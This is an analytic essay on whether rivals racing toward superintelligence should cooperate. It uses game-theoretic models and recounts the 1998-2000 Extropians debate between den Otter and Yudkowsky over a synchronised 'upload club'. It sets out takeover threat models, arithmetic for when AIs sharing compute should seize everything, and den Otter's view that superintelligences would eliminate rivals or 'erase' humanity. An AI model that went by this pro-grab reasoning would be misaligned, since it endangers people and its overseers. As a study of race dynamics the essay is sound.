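# Should rival groups racing to the Singularity join forces? The case for a shared project and the incentives to defect

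## What the race is, and what rivals could gain or lose by joining forces

The technological Singularity is the hypothetical creation of an intelligence greater than any human's, after which human forecasts would fail. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its familiar form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. Vinge reasoned that minds smarter than people would speed up technical progress, including the creation of still smarter minds in even less time. He saw four ways this could begin: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, computer interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

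Enthusiasts were discussing how to bring about the Singularity in the 1990s, and large companies and governments have since taken up the goal. Each contender has reason to fear what will happen if another gets there first. This raises the question of whether rivals would do better to pursue the goal together, or at least to agree on how they compete for it.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". It could be a machine or something of human origin. Texts from the 1990s often call such a mind a "Power" or an "SI".

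Uploading means moving or copying a human mind into a computer. The economist Robin Hanson described the procedure in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). Scientists would first learn to model small parts of the brain, such as single cells or synapses, well enough to predict how each responds to its neighbours. They would then take a particular brain apart, record the state and connections of every part, and run a model of the whole brain on a computer. The model would behave as the original person had. Hanson compared this to moving a program to a new type of machine without understanding how the program works, and he therefore thought uploads might arrive before anyone could write an artificial intelligence from scratch.

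An upload could run many times faster than a brain, and with further enhancement it might become a superintelligence. People on the mailing lists of the 1990s called that step "transcending" or "ascending". The winner of the race might therefore become a superintelligence instead of just building one. In *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999), a poster named den Otter held that a rational person would accept almost any sacrifice to delay the Singularity until able to transcend.

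### Why rivals hurry

The fear about superintelligence is that the first group to build it will gain control over everyone else, whereas a company that releases an ordinary product six months late can usually still sell it. This is called the winner-take-all assumption. Vinge's acceleration is one reason to believe it. If each generation of minds builds the next one faster, a lead of a few months could grow into a gap that no rival can close. *AGI and World Government*, a note from the research group Forethought, raises the possibility that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine that matches people in all areas) grows into a de facto world government.

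On that assumption, any time a group spends on caution helps the enemy. *Superintelligence 28*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, describes a "race dynamic" in which all sides sacrifice safety for a greater chance of winning.

Vinge did not believe that governments could stop the race by forbidding it. He thought the economic, military and even artistic advantage of every advance in automation was so compelling that a law or custom against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it less able than a machine without them, so competition would favour the dangerous version.

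This is a strong argument against a ban that binds only some competitors. It has less force against an arrangement that covers all of them and lets each see what the others are doing, because nobody is left to be the "someone else". Vinge asserted that progress would continue even if every government were in deadly fear of it, but he did not explain how such an arrangement would break down. He also wrote that even the largest avalanche starts from something small, and allowed that people might influence how the Singularity begins.

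In Time in 2023, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts described a present-day version of his argument, the worry that if a careful laboratory pauses, a more reckless one will decide the future. But *Against racing to AGI* questions whether the winner would completely dominate the losers, and Forethought's note also lists a future in which competitors soon catch up. If a lead is worth less, rivals have less reason to hurry.

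### What a coalition could offer

A coalition here is a set of rivals who agree to pursue the goal together, or to limit how they compete for it. Its most obvious advantage is size. In 1999, people who wanted to reach the Singularity founded a mailing list to pool, in the words of its charter, their "time, brains, influence, and money". By sharing solutions, partners also avoid the duplicate work that rivals do when they keep secrets. If nobody is close behind them, partners also have time to test what they build.

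The remaining gain is insurance against losing. Suppose five equal rivals compete for a divisible prize worth 100. Racing alone, each has a one-in-five chance of the whole prize, worth 20 on average. An equal share in a coalition is also worth 20, but it is certain. If losing also means a loss of 50, because the winner takes over the losers' affairs, racing is worth 20 − 40 = −20 on average, which is 40 less than the certain share. This insurance depends on the prize being divisible, so someone who thinks that only one mind can end up in charge would not expect a share.

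Members need not agree on why they joined. A selfish one can come for the insurance, an idealist for the slower and safer work.

In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) weighed a modern version of the idea, merging all Western efforts to build AGI. The possible gains they list include better use of resources, less racing between Western firms, and tighter security, since a single project gives intruders fewer places to attack.

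### What pulls a coalition apart

Defection means breaking the coalition's terms for private advantage, for example by advancing in secret. Defection becomes more tempting as the coalition makes progress, because a member who leaves late takes everyone's knowledge with it.

A free rider benefits from a joint effort while contributing less than a fair share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains that if the supply of a common good is inadequate, one person's contribution will not make it adequate, and if it is adequate, that person can benefit without contributing. The economist Mancur Olson built a general theory on this point in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act for their common interest, even when they agree completely on what it is, unless someone coerces them or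 offers each a separate reward for contributing.

Small groups do better, in Olson's account, though they usually stop short of the best level of effort, and their smaller members tend to exploit the larger ones. Suppose that a piece of safety research costs 15 and is worth 20 to the largest of five members and 10 to each of the others. The largest will pay for it alone, for a net gain of 5, while the other four gain 10 each without paying. A race with a handful of serious contenders is a small group, so some voluntary effort is likely. Much also depends on what the coalition produces, because it can deny a place in the uploading machine to someone who hasn't contributed, but it can't deny them the benefit of averting a catastrophe.

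The commitment problem is harder to solve. People don't believe a promise if the person making it will later be able to break it and will want to. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon illustrated this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers peace to an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. People often keep their word because they will meet again and the other side could punish them for cheating. Fearon pointed out that this fails here because the victim of the first betrayal may not survive to punish it.

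Fearon's model shows how a good bargain can fail between sides that understand each other perfectly. In an illustrative case, two sides divide something worth 1. The side that strikes first wins with probability 0.9, the other wins with probability 0.1, and each loses 0.2 by fighting, whoever wins. Each side then needs a share of at least 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 to prefer peace. Those shares add up to 1.4, so no division will hold, even though an even split, worth 0.5 to each, is better for both than an open fight at even odds, worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. In general, no self-enforcing peace exists once the advantage of striking first (here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8) exceeds the two sides' combined losses from fighting (0.4). In a race to the Singularity, the equivalent of striking first is finishing first in secret.

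A related problem is that a side that expects to grow stronger has trouble making a credible promise of restraint. Fearon wrote that Russia, before the First World War, might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans to avert an Austrian and German attack. But a stronger Russia would have had every reason to press its advantage, which made the deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this analysis to superintelligence and finds a significant risk that states will attack before a rival completes one.

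Fearon was cautious about claiming that the gunslingers' logic of striking first often causes wars by itself. Even in 1914, he noted, leaders did not think a first strike so valuable that no settlement could last, and they had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. This offers little reassurance about a race in which the decisive technology does not yet exist. One of his remedies may apply better, which is for a rising power to give away some of the sources of its new strength, as European states once did when they allowed their neighbours compensating gains. In a coalition, a leading member might hand over designs or accept joint custody of the computers.

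Partners must also agree on who gives the orders and who may switch the machine on, and the more decisive the prize, the more reason they have to fight over those roles. Forethought's best guess, though very uncertain, is that merging the Western projects would do net harm because it would concentrate power. *AI centralization and the one ring*, an essay about the same danger, concedes that separate developers may find it harder to coordinate on high safety standards.

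### Two games

Game theorists reduce such situations to small tables. Let two rivals, A and B, each choose between racing and holding back, with payoffs from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). A's payoff comes first. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side's favourite outcome is to race alone:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

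If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better by 1 in both cases, so A does better by racing however likely it thinks B is to hold back. The same reasoning applies to B, so both race and get 2 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. It swaps the top two payoffs:

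| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Holding back now has an expected payoff of 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p, and racing has one of 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Holding back is better when p, the chance that the other side also holds back, is above one half. A rival who is 60% sure of the other side's restraint can expect 2.8 from holding back and 2.6 from racing. At 40%, the figures are 2.2 and 2.4, so racing is better. Mutual restraint and mutual racing can therefore both last, since each side does best by doing what it expects the other to do.

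Fearon thought that two states would easily solve a stag hunt by talking, if coordination were really the only problem. But talking may not be enough with the payoffs in the table. Even a player who has decided to race gets 3 if the other holds back and only 2 if the other races, so that player would also promise restraint, and promises therefore help more when the other player can check them.

### Which game the race is

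Much of the dispute over cooperation is about which payoff table applies. One answer is in the title of a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organisation RAND, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race between states a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. Which table applies depends on how good the prize is and how dangerous it is to pursue.

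*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), by a philosophy teacher who posts as ikaxas, shows how the type of game depends on the risk of losing control. If nobody builds a superintelligence, both sides get 0. A side that builds one gains W if it keeps control of the machine. With probability q it loses control, and both sides suffer a disaster of size D. Racing against a rival who holds back is worth (1 − q)W − qD. If this value is above 0, each side is tempted to race alone, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is below 0, the game is a stag hunt. The threshold is q = W/(W + D). If disaster is as bad as victory is good, q must exceed 50% before restraint can hold. If disaster is 9 times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and at 99 times it falls to 1%.

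Even past that line, restraint can be imprudent. The model assumes that two racers have equal chances and that losing is as bad as winning is good. If the rival races, racing is better than holding back by (1 − q)W. If the rival holds back, restraint is better by qD − (1 − q)W. Weighted by how likely the rival is to do each, these differences favor holding back only if a side puts the chance of its rival's restraint above (1 − q)W/(qD). If disaster is 9 times as bad as victory is good, the game is already a stag hunt at a danger of 11%, but a side needs to be about 90% confident that its rival will hold back. At a danger of 20%, it needs to be about 44% confident.

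Fear of losing to a rival also raises how confident a side must be that the other will cooperate. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the required confidence rises from 44% to about 62%. As ikaxas notes, though, this fear never turns a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

Readers of the post objected to the sizes of the payoffs. One pointed out that victory could mean using the resources of the whole reachable universe for one's own values, which might outweigh even extinction. The same reader added that individual decision-makers could have a selfish reason to want superintelligence soon, since it might let them live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Ikaxas doubted that government leaders take this into account but allowed that heads of laboratories might. Two people who agree on every fact about the danger can therefore still face different payoffs.

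The fact that rivals are racing does not show that racing is in their interest. Grace (2026) draws this distinction in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, which imagines several cities, each hauling a large wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can do the same. Nobody is sure whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers, so the neighbours' effort is a poor reason for a city to pull harder.

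### Three kinds of coalition

The least demanding kind of coalition is an agreed pace. The projects promise to stay below some speed or to stop at some point, but they remain separate, keep their different aims and still duplicate each other's work. In a stag hunt, such an agreement needs only a way for each side to verify that the others are keeping it, because each wants to hold back once it is sure enough that the rest will. In a prisoner's dilemma, it also needs penalties. Racing there is always better by 1 than holding back, so a penalty larger than 1 is enough if every cheat is caught, but if inspectors catch only half, the penalty must be larger than 2.

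An agreed goal would make losing the race less bad. The projects remain separate, but all aim at the same result, such as a superintelligence that would treat everyone alike no matter who built it. If a rival's victory gives a project most of what it wanted, its payoff for holding back while the other races rises above 1, and it has less reason to hurry. But a project could secretly change its goal, and the others might not find out until the machine is running.

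A single joint project is the fullest form of cooperation. Members merge their teams and money and share the result, so no member has a separate team to race with. This offers the largest savings and the fullest insurance, but also brings the fight over control inside the organisation. Den Otter meant this kind of project in *Singularity mailing list* (1998), which urged readers to acquire wealth and set up their own superintelligence research facility.

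## The proposal for a joint upload project, 1998 to 2000

Den Otter put the idea to the Extropians mailing list. Ben Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* (2000) described the Extropians as futurists centred in California who wanted to advance every kind of technology as fast as possible and get rid of governments along the way. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) calls the list the birthplace of today's transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits by technical means. On such a list, den Otter hardly had to argue that superintelligence was possible, and he argued instead about who should become superintelligent and how.

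The exchange began on 7 September 1998 with a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who hoped to write a "seed AI", a program that would improve itself until it became a superintelligence. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) accepted that his reward might be a painful death for himself and the entire human race, and wrote that the odds hardly affected his dedication. Den Otter answered the same day. He wrote that only a handful of people understood what was coming, and that most of them were almost certainly transhumanists, many with scientific or technical talent. He argued that they could finish first if they began preparing at once, and that they should aim to turn humans into superintelligences and leave AI alone.

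Yudkowsky's first reply was discouraging. He wrote that the Extropians had no money or power, and that a nanotechnology company such as Zyvex or the laboratories at MIT had a better claim to be ahead. He added that each person had a different advantage, and that having all the Extropians work together would "simply slow things down".

Den Otter conceded the point about money, which he called a major flaw, but thought individual advantages were too small to matter. He would not trust Zyvex or MIT with his life. On 9 September he called his alternative a "Singularity Club", which would improve every member's chances of survival.

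Yudkowsky gave little evidence that cooperation would slow the work, but the claim is plausible for the project he had in mind, because a few people can write a program and each extra partner is one more person to consult. An upload project, however, would need brain surgeons, animal laboratories, computer builders and a great deal of money, which no Extropian had alone.

### Would uploads come before AI?

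Readers of *Extropy* magazine already knew the idea that people might upload themselves before anyone could write an AI. Hanson's 1994 essay in the magazine said this could happen if AI proved hard. Computers might reach the power of a human brain well before programmers knew how to give them human intelligence, and copying a brain would then be the quicker way to use the hardware.

Hanson expected a market for uploads, with investors paying for them because they could work. Since an upload could copy itself, he thought wages in some professions would fall to the lowest that any willing upload would accept. Some uploads might be "gods" compared with others, but he did not expect the first upload to take over the world. He thought everyone could do better by accepting uploads, or at worst taxing them, than by trying to delay them.

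Den Otter suspected that one or several laboratories would build expensive prototypes and that the Singularity would follow so quickly that the technology would never become mainstream. Unlike in Hanson's future, people who missed the first upload would have no chance to buy a later one, so in his view anyone serious about survival had to be in the first wave.

Den Otter also disagreed with Hanson about the method of uploading. He thought that taking a brain apart to run a model of it was useless to the person being uploaded, who would die while a copy lived on. He preferred a gradual change, in which implants and other hardware take over the brain's work until the biological parts are redundant.

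He thought uploading was probably harder than creating a conscious AI, so he concluded that transhumanists should put extra effort into uploading and strongly discourage attempts to build conscious machines. This would have taken a great deal of discouragement if Yudkowsky's timetable from July 1999 was right. It put nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) in 2015, AI beyond the human level in 2020, uploading in 2040, and uploading for the average person in 2060.

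Den Otter calculated from these dates that someone would have to hold AI back for 20 years, which he called very hard but feasible. Yudkowsky replied that the 2040 date was for uploading one person, probably destructively, with an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He put gentle uploading for a whole group at 2060, which doubled the delay to 40 years.

### Why a person who trusts nobody should join a group

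Den Otter started from the claim that any superintelligence other than yourself is a threat to you. He thought altruism and honour had evolved because humans are weak and have to cooperate. A superintelligence would need nobody, and it would be safer the more of its surroundings it controlled, because other minds would be possible competitors. He applied this to former humans as well as machines, since even the most benevolent person might turn genocidal after changing so much.

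Max More, another leading member of the list, objected that even extremely powerful beings should gain from cooperation and exchange. Den Otter answered that, beyond a certain level of personal power, the drawbacks of having competitors outweigh the benefits. Yudkowsky attacked the premise about selfishness, arguing that survival helps with many goals, but someone whose goal is the greatest sum of human pleasure might sensibly die for it. He put the chance that superintelligences would be benevolent at 50%.

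The case for the club can still hold despite this objection, because it does not depend on every superintelligence being hostile. In January 2000 den Otter assumed, for the sake of argument, a 50% chance that AI would cause human extinction, though he privately thought the danger much greater. If an AI leaves you a 50% chance of living, a group that offers 60% is the better choice. The argument therefore requires that the group can offer better odds.

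Den Otter admitted that he would have loved to be the first superintelligence, but thought it "hardly realistic". He would need partners with money and skill, and any of them might become what he feared, so nobody could have a head start. Yudkowsky had read him as not wanting anyone else to transcend. Den Otter corrected him in November 1999, saying that he objected only to others transcending before him. If the whole team transcended at the same moment, everyone would have an equal chance.

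When Mike Lorrey, another list member, asked den Otter whom he trusted, den Otter said he trusted no one and that this was why he had proposed a group.

The reasoning seems to undermine itself, because if every other superintelligence is a threat, uploading with 999 partners creates 999 threats. Den Otter answered that altruism is useful among peers and becomes obsolete once one mind is so far ahead that the others pose no immediate danger. He therefore expected several superintelligences created at once to reach some compromise, though they might fight. This hope of peace depends on their staying roughly equal, and Yudkowsky put the chance of keeping a very large group advancing at the same pace at zero.

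### From getting rich to "all bets are off"

Under the plan, members would first acquire wealth "by any effective means" and use it to set up a research facility. Den Otter called this arguably the most useful thing a transhumanist organisation could do. Meanwhile they would follow progress in implants, nanotechnology and AI, and enhance their own intelligence with anything reasonably safe and effective.

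The project's members might also have to leave Earth. Den Otter thought people needed a working space colony before anyone had practical nanotechnological weapons. A colony would also give them more time. If medicine could stop people dying of old age, he wrote, the members would be in much less of a rush and could work on uploading from a safe distance while each kept a close eye on the others.

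Researchers would test the procedure on rodents, dogs and monkeys. Den Otter reasoned that if it worked on an ape, it would most likely work on a human. Human volunteers would come next, preferably people who did not grasp the full potential of uploading. He called the reason "obvious" without explaining it, but presumably a volunteer who did grasp that potential might try to keep the head start. He suggested serious gamers, who might queue up for the "ultimate game". He hoped to leave their brains intact so that they could return, but the volunteers would still bear the greatest risk while understanding the plan least.

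These tests would show whether a mind could move into a computer but, as Yudkowsky pointed out, not whether it could safely become a superintelligence. Den Otter proposed that each upload run slow copies of itself, try changes on them, and adopt whatever worked. Yudkowsky asked whether the copies would mind being killed afterwards.

Den Otter wanted "dumb" AI, meaning a powerful computer with no will of its own, to run the upload sequence. The members might go into separate, self-sufficient capsules that would then shoot off into space, so that any fight would take place in the physical world. Or they might share one computer and fight or merge in virtual reality. He thought a merged mind might be a reasonable compromise, though unappealing to individualists.

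Non-sentient software might keep the uploads equal for a time, but sooner or later each would act in his own interest. Den Otter had admitted this in 1998, saying that everyone would upload and become more intelligent at the same time, and then "all bets are off". He added the following year that what happened next would no longer be a human problem.

The club's agreement thus covered only the period before members began competing with each other. It promised them no share of the prize, so it didn't insure them against losing, as a coalition can. Five equal members who fight until one is left each have a one-in-five chance of winning, the same as five equal rivals who race separately. Any benefits had to come from a better chance that someone in the group would beat the AI builders, more time for tests, and the possibility that equals would make peace.

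### Do motives matter?

In December 1999 den Otter repeated his call for an "ascension initiative" in reply to Yudkowsky, who had offered to put den Otter's group through the uploading machinery, start them all up simultaneously and walk away. Alternatively, the group could upload Yudkowsky without enhancing him and let him act as judge, or he could write a specialised AI to do the job.

Den Otter worried that someone as clever as Yudkowsky could hide almost anything in source code, but he called the specialised AI an elegant compromise that would give Yudkowsky his Singularity and the others "their shot at godhood". He argued that people who wanted to save the world, cause a Singularity or gain something for themselves all needed "more or less the same thing", so it would be wise to cooperate.

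The claim is strongest for tools and money, since a brain scanner works equally well whether its owner is selfish or idealistic. Yudkowsky, who regarded enhanced humans as a means to AI, offered to contribute advice, brain scans and genetic material to any intelligence enhancement project that den Otter started. The two also agreed about space travel. Den Otter wrote that getting off the planet soon was in everyone's interest and that they could sort out their differences later.

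Different motives can make it easier to agree on who goes first. Den Otter insisted on being among the first because he wanted to experience the result personally. Yudkowsky could offer to stay behind because he wanted only that a Singularity happen, and did not need to be uploaded himself. An altruist can also wait if the first uploads are charitable, and Yudkowsky remarked that it would then be much safer to be in the second wave, after others had taken the risks. Synchronised uploading was mainly a device for people who shared the same selfish motive and so could not let each other go first.

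The choice between AI and uploading was harder to settle. Yudkowsky counted either a superintelligent AI or an enhanced upload as success, while den Otter regarded AI as a last resort, for example if self-replicating nanomachines were already consuming the planet. Yudkowsky said that den Otter would see Yudkowsky's success as a failure, but that he would
 count den Otter's success as his own. He could therefore support the upload project and still have good reason to keep working on AI.

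This difference also led them to disagree about speed. Suppose that without any delay AI has a 30% chance of arriving first, uploading 1%, and a catastrophe 69%, and that a long delay changes these figures to 10%, 10% and 80%. The delay raises the chance of success from 1% to 10% for someone who accepts only uploading, but lowers it from 31% to 20% for someone who accepts either route. These numbers are invented, but they show how two people can agree about all the probabilities and still disagree about whether to slow down. Yudkowsky objected to being asked to wait, not to den Otter trying.

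The disagreement over what should happen to everyone outside the project was even deeper. Someone who wants to save the world would join in order to help those outsiders, and could hardly accept den Otter's terms. Den Otter said that some of the uploads might choose to uplift the rest later. In March 2000, Yudkowsky described the plan as uploading first and then erasing the rest of humanity. Den Otter replied that the erasing was "optional", and that all ascending minds would do it if it was the most logical course.

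Den Otter gave altruists a better argument for joining, though it contradicts his claim that motives do not matter. He reasoned that if uploads kept the main parts of their personalities, the altruists among them would protect ordinary humans, and the others would probably not risk a lethal conflict over it. Altruists would then have a strong reason to join, because having more of them among the uploads would make outsiders safer. If personalities changed beyond recognition, he thought humanity would be no worse off than after an AI takeover. Yudkowsky thought this second outcome was much more likely, and added that the long wait for uploading would leave more time for a war that killed everyone.

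### Who could join, and what were their chances?

In principle, anyone could join. Den Otter said he had told hundreds of people about the coming changes through the web, and almost none would listen. He thought people excluded themselves by not caring, or by giving in to defeatism or wishful thinking. As long as good security stopped anyone from ascending secretly, a group of almost any size could share the work, just as volunteers had lent their computers to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

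Den Otter also rejected Lorrey's suggestion of a moral test for members, using lie detectors and an oath of office. He thought these would catch only bad liars and the openly unstable, that the rich and powerful would have no reason to submit to them, and that nobody could predict the ethics of a mind after enhancement.

The project was less open than it seemed. Early uploads would be expensive, and den Otter advised anyone who wanted to be in the first wave to get rich. Someone who understood the plan but had no money or useful skill might still not get a place. Den Otter's defence also doesn't account for people who understand the plan but refuse to join because they do not want superhuman minds to exist, and who would have to live with the consequences anyway.

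Yudkowsky put den Otter's chance of being among the first six uploads at one in a billion (six places for about six billion people), or 1% on extremely optimistic assumptions. He gave AI a 10% chance of being benevolent even on extremely pessimistic assumptions, so he considered AI the better bet by ten to one. Den Otter asked why there should be only six places when there could be 600 or 6,000. He also said that his real competitors were a small financial and technological elite, far fewer than six billion people, and that many of them did not fully understand what their machines could do.

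In July 1999 he estimated that with a mass upload, the chance of survival was probably better than 10% for everyone and up to 50% for the participants, depending on how fast AI, nanotechnology and other fields progressed. He called it a long shot, but the only one that made sense.

He did not show how he reached these figures, and the 50% requires very favourable assumptions. Suppose a member whose project loses the race still has Yudkowsky's pessimistic 10% chance of surviving under an AI. If the uploads are certain to live in peace, the project must win about 44% of the time to give its members a 50% chance of survival. If a member has only an even chance of surviving among the uploads, the project must win every time. If only one mind in a thousand can survive, each member's chance is at most 0.1% even when the project wins. Yudkowsky pressed this point in March 2000, and den Otter replied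 that 0.1% control over a situation was still better than none.

In 1998 he openly accepted that the most likely outcome was failure and death, but he thought he had nothing to lose by trying, which was also why he had signed up to have his body frozen when he died. That attitude makes sense for someone who expects to die anyway, but Yudkowsky thought he had a safer alternative. *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (Yudkowsky, 2000) argued that uploading a thousand people at once before 2015 was unrealistic and that even a selfish person should support a single AI that would enforce rules between all other minds.

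Den Otter eventually conceded that Yudkowsky's approach would make sense, as the "last desperate effort of a dying race", if nanotechnology was fairly easy and soon became uncontrollable, and if strong AI was much easier than upgrading humans. Yudkowsky answered that they were in that situation.

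## Whether members of the upload group could trust one another

Members of den Otter's upload group had little reason to trust each other, given his own view of human nature. They would pool their money and skills for years, upload at the same moment, and owe each other nothing afterwards. At almost every stage, a member could gain by breaking the agreement.

### Advancing in secret

The simplest way to cheat was to upload before the agreed date. Den Otter wanted a good security system to prevent this but did not describe one. In August 1999, he wrote that joining gave everyone an equal chance, and that people who let the others cheat them would have only themselves to blame.

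Yudkowsky thought few people would help a project whose members openly planned to become gods and crush everyone else, because evolution had made humans very alert to being exploited. He also argued that far cruder programs would already have transcended by the time a group could run 6,000 people on one computer and upgrade them together. Timing is a problem within the group too, because a cheat needs to upload only one person. The equipment for one secret upload will probably exist well before the equipment for the whole membership.

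*Defect or Cooperate*, a 2018 post, suggests a way to work out how good the security must be. It is about AIs that share a pool of computers, but the arithmetic also fits uploads. Let F be the chance that a member who tries to grab everything succeeds, and suppose that a member who tries and fails gets nothing. Let G be the chance that the deal holds, in which case each of the n members gets 1/n of the prize. If someone else's grab succeeds, a loyal member gets nothing. Assume that members have linear utility, meaning that twice as much of the prize is worth twice as much to them.

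If the whole prize is worth 1, a grab is worth F × 1 + (1 − F) × 0 = F. Loyalty is worth G × 1/n + (1 − G) × 0 = G/n. A member therefore grabs when F is greater than G/n.

The post's example is an AI that cares only about making paperclips and shares the computers with nine others. If the others stop 99% of grabs, F is 0.01 and G is about 0.99, so loyalty is worth 0.099 and a grab 0.01. If they stop 90%, loyalty is worth 0.09 and a grab 0.1, so a grab is slightly better. If they stop only half, a grab is worth ten times as much as loyalty, and everyone defects at once.

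Larger groups need better security because each share is smaller. If G equals 1 − F, as in these examples, members stay loyal only when security stops more than n/(n + 1) of attempts. That is about 91% for ten members and 99.9% for a thousand. Den Otter wanted many members for their money and skills, but each new member made a successful grab more attractive compared with a share. New members can also help keep watch, so F may fall as the group grows, but it has to fall about as fast as the share does to keep members loyal.

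Few people would find the whole solar system a thousand times better than a thousandth of it. If a member got half as much satisfaction from the small share as from the whole, a grab would be worthwhile only when F was greater than G/2. This would make a large group much safer, but den Otter's plan did not promise anyone a share. If the uploads fight until one is left, a loyal member has only a 1/n chance of getting the whole solar system, which is also what a cheat hopes to seize. A grab is then worthwhile whenever F > G/n, as before, even for someone who cares very little about having more.

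A reader of the post remarked that mutual restraint mostly works among 7.5 billion humans, none of whom has taken over very much for very long. But the reader suspected that this is due less to restraint than to humans' short lives, fragile bodies and limited ability to improve themselves. An upload would escape at least some of these limits.

### Keeping the upgrades in step

Members could also become unequal without anyone cheating. If one upload became 10% more capable with each round of improvements and another became 11% more capable, after 100 rounds the second would be about two and a half times as capable as the first. Den Otter's method of testing changes on slow copies of oneself would produce such differences by luck, since some experiments would work and others would not. To keep the group equal, the lucky members would have to wait for the rest just when they had the most to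 gain by going ahead.

In November 1999 Yudkowsky described how he would upgrade an upload. Two people would take turns working on suspended versions, so that both could improve and gain experience, while a third with an ordinary human mind supervised. This is cautious, because someone is always awake to notice a mistake, but taking turns also means that one person is usually ahead. Yudkowsky thought that any of the three would probably have a chance to seize power. Den Otter would therefore need a more complicated and error-prone arrangement, and Yudkowsky asked him how he planned to synchronise the upgrades perfectly.

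Den Otter admitted that his non-sentient software was only a temporary answer. In December he added that replacing the brain gradually, the method he preferred, would presumably remove many of the risks of synchronised uploading. Small steps would give the other members more time to notice a lead and respond to it, but they would also stretch the process over years, during which a rich member could quietly buy the next improvement before anyone else. In March 2000 Yudkowsky still called synchronisation physically implausible.

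### Who runs the machines

Somebody would have to operate the equipment while the members were inside it. Yudkowsky had offered to do this, or to serve as an unenhanced upload who judged the upgrades.

Den Otter thought Yudkowsky was probably more trustworthy than most people, but would not call his offer altruism, since Yudkowsky would not be giving up what he cared about most. That is an advantage for the other members, because a judge who gets what he wants by doing the job honestly is less tempted to cheat. But Yudkowsky also thought AI was a better route than uploading, and as judge he would control the machines when he could most easily act on that opinion.

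An unenhanced judge would also struggle to do the job. He could measure how much computing power each upload used and stop any that ran too fast, but he would soon be unable to follow their thoughts or recognise a trick. If the group enhanced him enough to understand the others, he would be the one with a head start.

Yudkowsky's own standards ruled out a human judge. In March 1999, he wrote that if he had to safeguard his own interests, he would trust only a mind whose source code he could see. He said he would trust Elisson, an AI he had described in his writing, more than himself. The specialised AI he had also offered would meet this standard, but den Otter worried that it might contain hidden code. To settle that worry, the members would need a programmer as able as Yudkowsky whom they trusted more than him.

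### What enhancement does to a promise

Yudkowsky imagined that the huge organisation that first had uploading technology would pass over den Otter and choose someone like Lee Daniel Crocker to upload first. Crocker was another list member, whom Yudkowsky considered altruistic and respectful of other people's goals.

Crocker replied, "I wouldn't trust me if I were them." He tolerated people with other goals because he valued intellectual competition, hoped they might reform, and could not prove his own goals were better. But he said that if he became a superintelligence and concluded that the world would be better with some people's atoms put to another use, he would be more committed to rationality than to humanity. He also said, in a passage Lorrey quoted in full, that he was an altruist because he could not get what he wanted without cooperating with others, and that his attitude would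 probably change if he could.

This fits Crocker's 1998 argument that selfish people who think about the long run behave well because they deal with others many times, and that people who hope to live forever have even more reason to do so. The argument works as long as the other people remain useful or able to retaliate. A superintelligence that could do without its former partners, or kill them, would have no such reason to behave well. Crocker was honest about his motives, so he would have passed a test of honesty.

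Lorrey took the admission seriously. He thought the big obstacle to reaching the Singularity would be integrity and trust, not technology. He wanted to find people whose sense of who they were depended on keeping their word, so that they would keep a promise to do no harm even after humanity could no longer punish them.

Den Otter had other objections to testing candidates with lie detectors. Candidates could bribe the investigators, he said, and nobody could be sure that everyone who might upload had been tested. He also asked who would decide what counted as ethical.

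Lorrey next proposed that, in addition to being screened, the first uploads accept built-in restrictions, like the laws against harming humans in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. The restrictions would last until a fixed number of people had uploaded, perhaps 10,000. After that, the others could limit the damage any one person might do. Lorrey thought this would preserve Crocker's motive for altruism, since each upload would still have to get along with thousands of equals.

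This is a better safeguard than an oath because it does not require everyone to remain good after enhancement. But it works only if the 10,000 are equals. Unless the restrictions also stop the early uploads from improving themselves, the first could be far ahead by the time the last arrives, and the others would be unable to restrain it. Whoever installs and removes the restrictions would also have power over all the uploads. And a rule against harm is open to interpretation by a mind much cleverer than the people who wrote it.

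Den Otter accepted that enhancement would change him. He said he was already in some ways the opposite of what he had been at 2, 5 or 12, but still considered himself the same person. He was content to change again as long as he stayed conscious and reasonably in control. Yudkowsky asked why it mattered whose mind the superintelligence had started from if they would all end up the same. Den Otter answered that someone else living on after his death was of little use to him.

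That may be a good reason to want a place in the group, but it makes him a difficult partner. Someone who expects to become a very different person cannot promise much on that person's behalf. Yudkowsky thought human minds were especially unreliable because they were not designed to survive changes to their basic structure. He said that even for purely selfish reasons, he would rather trust an AI than an uploaded version of himself.

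### What a place in the group was worth

The members could still turn on each other after winning. Yudkowsky allowed that they could all be safe if the laws of physics gave defence an absolute advantage over attack, but he considered this extremely unlikely, given the history of weapons. If attack was stronger, the uploads would fight until one of them controlled everything.

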